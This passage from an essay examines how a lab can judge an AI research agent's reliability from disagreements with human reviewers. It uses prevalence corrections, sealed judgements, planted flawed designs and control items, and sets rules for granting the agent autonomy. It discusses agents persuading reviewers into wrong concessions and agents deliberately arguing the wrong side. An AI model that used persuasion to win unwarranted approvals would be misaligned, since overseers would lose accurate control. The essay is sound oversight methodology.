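Even a lab that sends a random sample of disagreements to adjudicators will leave most of them to its reviewers, and for those it knows only who conceded. That is still useful if the lab also knows how often reviewers concede when the agent is right (a) and when it is wrong (c). Rearranging the formula for the win rate gives

W = c + q(a − c),

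and solving for the share of disagreements in which the agent is right gives

q = (W − c) / (a − c).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is. In a log of disagreements, a concession corresponds to a positive result, and the agent being right corresponds to having the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same correction when language models grade other models' answers.

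Lee and colleagues also calculate that the uncorrected figure, W, exceeds q whenever q is below c / (1 − a + c). If reviewers concede 90% of the time when the agent is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, W is too high for every agent that is right in fewer than 86% of its disagreements. If c is 15% and a is still 90%, W is too high only for agents that are right in fewer than 60%.

### What 75 wins in 100 disagreements are worth

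The two agents from the earlier example had logs that looked the same. Each had won 75 of 100 disagreements, and a was 90% for both. For the agent with c = 60%, q = (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. For the agent with c = 15%, q = (0.75 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.8.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. A win rate of 75% over 100 disagreements has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The lab divides this by a − c to get the margin for q, which is 28 points in one case and 11 in the other.

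| | c = 60% | c = 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of q | 50% | 80% |
| 95% interval, with a and c known exactly | 22–78% | 69–91% |
| 95% interval, with a and c each estimated from 50 cases | 11–89% | 65–95% |
| Estimate of q if the lab's figure for c is 10 points too low | 63% | 82% |
| Estimate of q if the lab's figure for c is 10 points too high | 25% | 77% |

The wider intervals come from a formula that Lee and colleagues give for the variance of the corrected estimate:

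variance = [W(1 − W)/n + (1 − q)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + q² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − c)².

Here n is the number of logged disagreements, m₀ the number of test cases in which the agent was wrong, and m₁ the number in which it was right. The interval is q plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues adjust it slightly for small samples. They suggest starting with about ten test cases of each kind, then collecting more of the kind that adds more uncertainty. The agent should be wrong in about 62 of every 100 test cases if c is 60%, but in only about 23 if c is 15%.

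*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is nearly useless when a and c are close together. The correction also fails when either is estimated from very few cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an AI judge that checked whether recommended films existed in a catalogue. The researchers had only three known examples of films that didn't, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

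To measure how good its agent is, a lab should therefore work on lowering c before it collects more wins. If reviewers of the 50% agent conceded in only 15% of the cases where it was wrong, instead of 60%, the margin of error after 100 disagreements would fall from 28 points to 13. With c still at 60%, the lab would need about 470 disagreements for the same precision. More disagreements also wouldn't correct a wrong estimate of c, so the lab could end up with a narrow interval around the wrong answer. Lowering c to 15% would also prevent errors, reducing false concessions from 30 per 100 disagreements to 7 or 8.

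### Sealing a judgement before the AI argues

To see how often reviewers give way, a lab can have each reviewer read the proposed experiment and write down whether she thinks the control is adequate, and how sure she is, before she opens the agent's defence of it. The lab can then compare this first judgement with her final one. The written judgements also reveal objections that reviewers never raised. If reviewers write down objections to 60 designs but the log has only 40 disagreements, they dropped 20 without raising them.

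Sealed judgements show how often reviewers change their minds, but the lab needs to know who was right before it can divide the changes between a and c. Each judgement takes a few minutes, which a busy reviewer may not have, so a lab might ask for them on a random sample of designs. The method fails if the reviewer writes "probably fine" every time to get through the queue, or if she has already seen the agent's view. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges the second problem in its own data, where the form people used to label items displayed the AI judge's verdict.

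Committing to an answer first may also change how often people concede. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that make people think before they accept an easy answer. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one forcing design, people chose for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

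| | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong: people chose its ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: people chose the correct ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All meals: people chose the correct ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Over all the meals, the forcing designs brought no significant improvement, probably because people also rejected some good suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time in the comparison designs and about 67% in the forcing designs.

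By this rough calculation, the gap between how often people followed right suggestions and how often they followed wrong ones grew from 8 points to 19, so agreement with the AI became better evidence that it was right. The percentages only approximate a and c, because some people would have chosen the AI's ingredient without its help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show how much committing first achieves alone. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. But the family doctors in the skin lesion experiment also diagnosed first, and wrong AI output still misled many of them.

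A reviewer who has committed to a judgement in writing might also become stubborn. Buçinca and colleagues mention evidence that people resist unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea. Suppose sealing lowers c from 60% to 40% but also lowers a from 90% to 70%. The difference a − c is still 30 points, so the correction is about as imprecise as before. If the agent is right in half of its disagreements, reviewers would reach the correct outcome just as often as before (65%). If it is right in 80% of them, the share of correct outcomes would fall from 80% to 68%. A lab that introduces sealed judgements should therefore measure a as well as c.

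People also liked the more effective forcing designs less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse. Reviewers who resent a form will probably fill it in carelessly.

### Planting disagreements with known answers

Airports can measure how often screeners miss a threat. The X-ray system projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto a fraction of real bags, typically 1–4%. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection.

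A lab could similarly have its agent defend a control condition that an unpublished experiment has already shown to be inadequate. The reviewer decides as usual, and the lab then tells her that the disagreement was planted, before anyone runs the proposed experiment. Anthropic used much the same method when it inserted dangerous commands among its testers' approval requests.

The lab calculates c only from the planted flawed designs that a reviewer objects to. If she sees 100 flawed designs, objects to 40 and then concedes 10 of those, c is 25%. She missed the flaw in the other 60, so 70 bad designs would have gone ahead. To measure a, the lab also has to plant sound designs that look wrong at first, just as airports that project only threats onto X-ray images of bags would have to add harmless items to measure false alarms.

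*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. That is enough to sort screeners roughly. For decisions with consequences for an individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which by their formula would take about 170 projections, and ideally more than 0.9, which would take about 390.

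A lab that only wants c for its whole team needs fewer, since 100 planted errors that reviewers object to would give a margin of error of about 10 points. But if planted cases made up 3% of a reviewer's forty disagreements a day, she would take about four months to reach 100, and by then the lab might have replaced the model. A higher share would be faster but would waste more of her time. It would also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be.

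Reviewers may also recognise the plants. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A screener who notices that a gun seems to pass through the heel of a shoe gets credit for finding it, although a real gun would have been harder to see. Reviewers would just as easily catch an agent that usually argues well and suddenly defends an absurd control, and the lab's estimate of c would be too low. The best plants are probably real mistakes by the agent that someone discovered later.

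Adding more plants can't solve this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample narrows the interval but doesn't remove the assumption that the error rates carry over to the cases of interest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on that assumption when it estimates how often different reviewers of a paper make similar points. It applies a classifier's error rates, measured on 164 pairs, to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption as a limitation. The plants don't need the same proportion of right and wrong positions as real disagreements, though, because the lab measures a and c separately.

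### Assigning sides and settling disputes later

If a lab assigns the agent's side by coin flip, as Anthropic did in its trial with data analysts, it can estimate a and c separately only if it knows the right answer. If there is a right answer that nobody knows yet, the lab learns only the average of a and c, because the coin puts the agent on the right side about half the time. For example, if reviewers follow the agent 75% of the time, a could be 90% and c 60%, or both could be 75%, in which case a concession is no evidence of who was right.

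The method makes the agent argue against the better position half the time, so a lab shouldn't use it for decisions that can't be reversed. The agent also has to mislead its reviewers for a while. The result may be too low, since models argue better for what they already believe.

The lab can avoid this artificiality by waiting for later evidence. It goes back to old disagreements once experiments have settled them and marks who was right, which gives q, a and c for real cases. Chan and colleagues include "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" among the measures they want AI companies to track, and say these take the most effort of their oversight measures. To settle the dispute over the control, the lab would have to pay for the two days of computing that the reviewer gave up on. No experiment could settle many disputes over interpretation.

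Relying on whatever evidence happens to turn up can also make the estimates of a and c too low, because someone usually runs the extra control when a reviewer holds her ground but usually not when she concedes. Take the 50% agent, whose reviewers held in 25 of 100 disagreements and conceded in 75. Suppose the lab learns the truth about all 25 holds (the agent was right in 5 and wrong in 20) but only about 15 of the concessions (right in 9 and wrong in 6). In these 40 cases, a is 9/14, or 64%, and c is 6/26, or 23%, while the true figures are 90% and 60%. Using the lower figures in the correction would give a q of 126%.

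Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. The lab can correct for it by picking the 15 concessions at random and counting each one five times, because each represents five concessions. That brings a and c back to 90% and 60%.

### Control items for drifting standards

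Reviewers' standards can change between measurements. Researchers at Duke University asked 63 scientists in six departments to rate research ideas on two occasions. Each time, a scientist rated six AI-generated ideas and one written by people. The human-written idea was the same both times, so any change in its rating came from the scientist.

The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the analysis, with 57 scientists, the rise was 0.61. Individual ratings were much less stable than the average. The two ratings of the same idea had a reliability of only 0.59, and a change in one scientist's rating had to exceed 4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency.

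Between the two occasions, the researchers had used the first ratings to improve how their system selected AI ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the scientists had also raised their ratings of the unchanged idea. After subtracting each scientist's own change, the researchers found no sign of improvement (the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45). The scientists weighted originality, clarity and other criteria about the same both times, so they seem to have varied in how generous they were rather than in what they valued.

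A lab could use control items in the same way by putting a fixed set of old disputes to its reviewers every quarter. If the agent's win rate rose from 69% to 77% while concessions on the unchanged disputes rose from 50% to 58%, the lab would have no reason to think the agent had improved. The set has to be fairly large, because with 20 disputes the concession rate could easily move by 10 points by chance. Reviewers will also remember striking cases, so the lab should rotate those cases among people who haven't seen them.

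### Rules for granting autonomy

The estimates above suggest some rules for a lab that still wants to use the record when it decides on an agent's permissions.

The lab should use the lower end of the interval for q. Suppose it will let an agent choose its own control conditions once the lab is confident that the agent is right in at least 70% of disagreements about them. For an agent with 75 wins in 100, the lower end would be 22% if c were 60%, far below the threshold. If c were 15%, it would be 69%, and another 100 disagreements with the same win rate would raise it to 72%. Under this rule, the lab can reach a decision sooner by making its reviewers more careful, whereas a rule based on W would give the lab an incentive to use reviewers who give way.

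A disagreement should count as evidence about the agent only if something other than the reviewer's concession settled it, such as a later experiment or a blind adjudicator's verdict, and only if the lab chose the cases at random. One hundred logged concessions and refusals give the lab about as much information as 12 disagreements with a known answer if c is 60%, and about as much as 48 if c is 15%. The lab can use the corrected win rate as a cross-check on the settled cases. Blind verdicts need correcting too, because adjudicators make mistakes. If they side with the agent 85% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, an agent that wins 72% of their verdicts is right in (0.72 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20), or 80%, of its disagreements.

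Different types of task need separate records. Imagine an agent that is right in 76 of 80 disputes about code and in 8 of 20 disputes about what a result means. It is wrong in most disputes about interpretation, so its combined score of 84% doesn't justify letting it interpret its own results. The value of c probably also differs between the two types, since reviewers can check code by running it but can't check an interpretation that way. Disputes within one project may also share a cause, which would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, and a lab could resample whole projects.

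The lab should stop counting old wins, and stop using its old figures for a and c, at the latest when a new model takes over the name. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for another model assumes that the judge behaves the same way with both. A new version that argues better may break that assumption. If the new version is right in half of its disagreements and raises c from 15% to 40%, it will win 65% of them, and a lab that still used the old c would estimate q at 67% instead of 50%.

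### The objection that the rules slow research

Together, these rules could make a good agent wait a long time to qualify. A lab with 50 settled disagreements a quarter, spread over four types of task, has about 12 of each. Even if the agent is right in all 12, the 95% interval for its accuracy starts at 74%. One mistake lowers that to about 62%. If wins stop counting when the model changes, the agent may be replaced before it qualifies. Meanwhile, reviewers spend hours on approvals and block some good work, which matters if the agent's research is supposed to make AI safer.

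How much time the delay wastes depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose reviewers concede 90% of the time when it is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong. In 100 disagreements with an agent that is right 90% of the time, they block 9 good decisions and stop 8 or 9 bad ones. If a bad decision does about as much harm as blocking a good one, review adds little here and most of the time it takes is wasted. With an agent that is right half of the time, they block 5 good decisions and stop 42 or 43 bad ones. Skipping the rules therefore avoids wasted time only if the lab has the more reliable agent.

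The wait is also shortest where experiments can settle disputes quickly. A lab can pay to settle more of them, or start with a narrow permission, such as choosing controls for experiments that take less than a day. It can use an older version's results to decide which permissions to test first, as long as it doesn't count those results as the new version's wins. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working under review.

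The objection is stronger for disputes over interpretation, because an agent might never collect enough settled cases to qualify. A lab may reasonably give it some freedom anyway where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. That would justify letting it interpret a pilot study that someone will repeat, but not letting it decide whether a deception test is good enough to clear a model for release.
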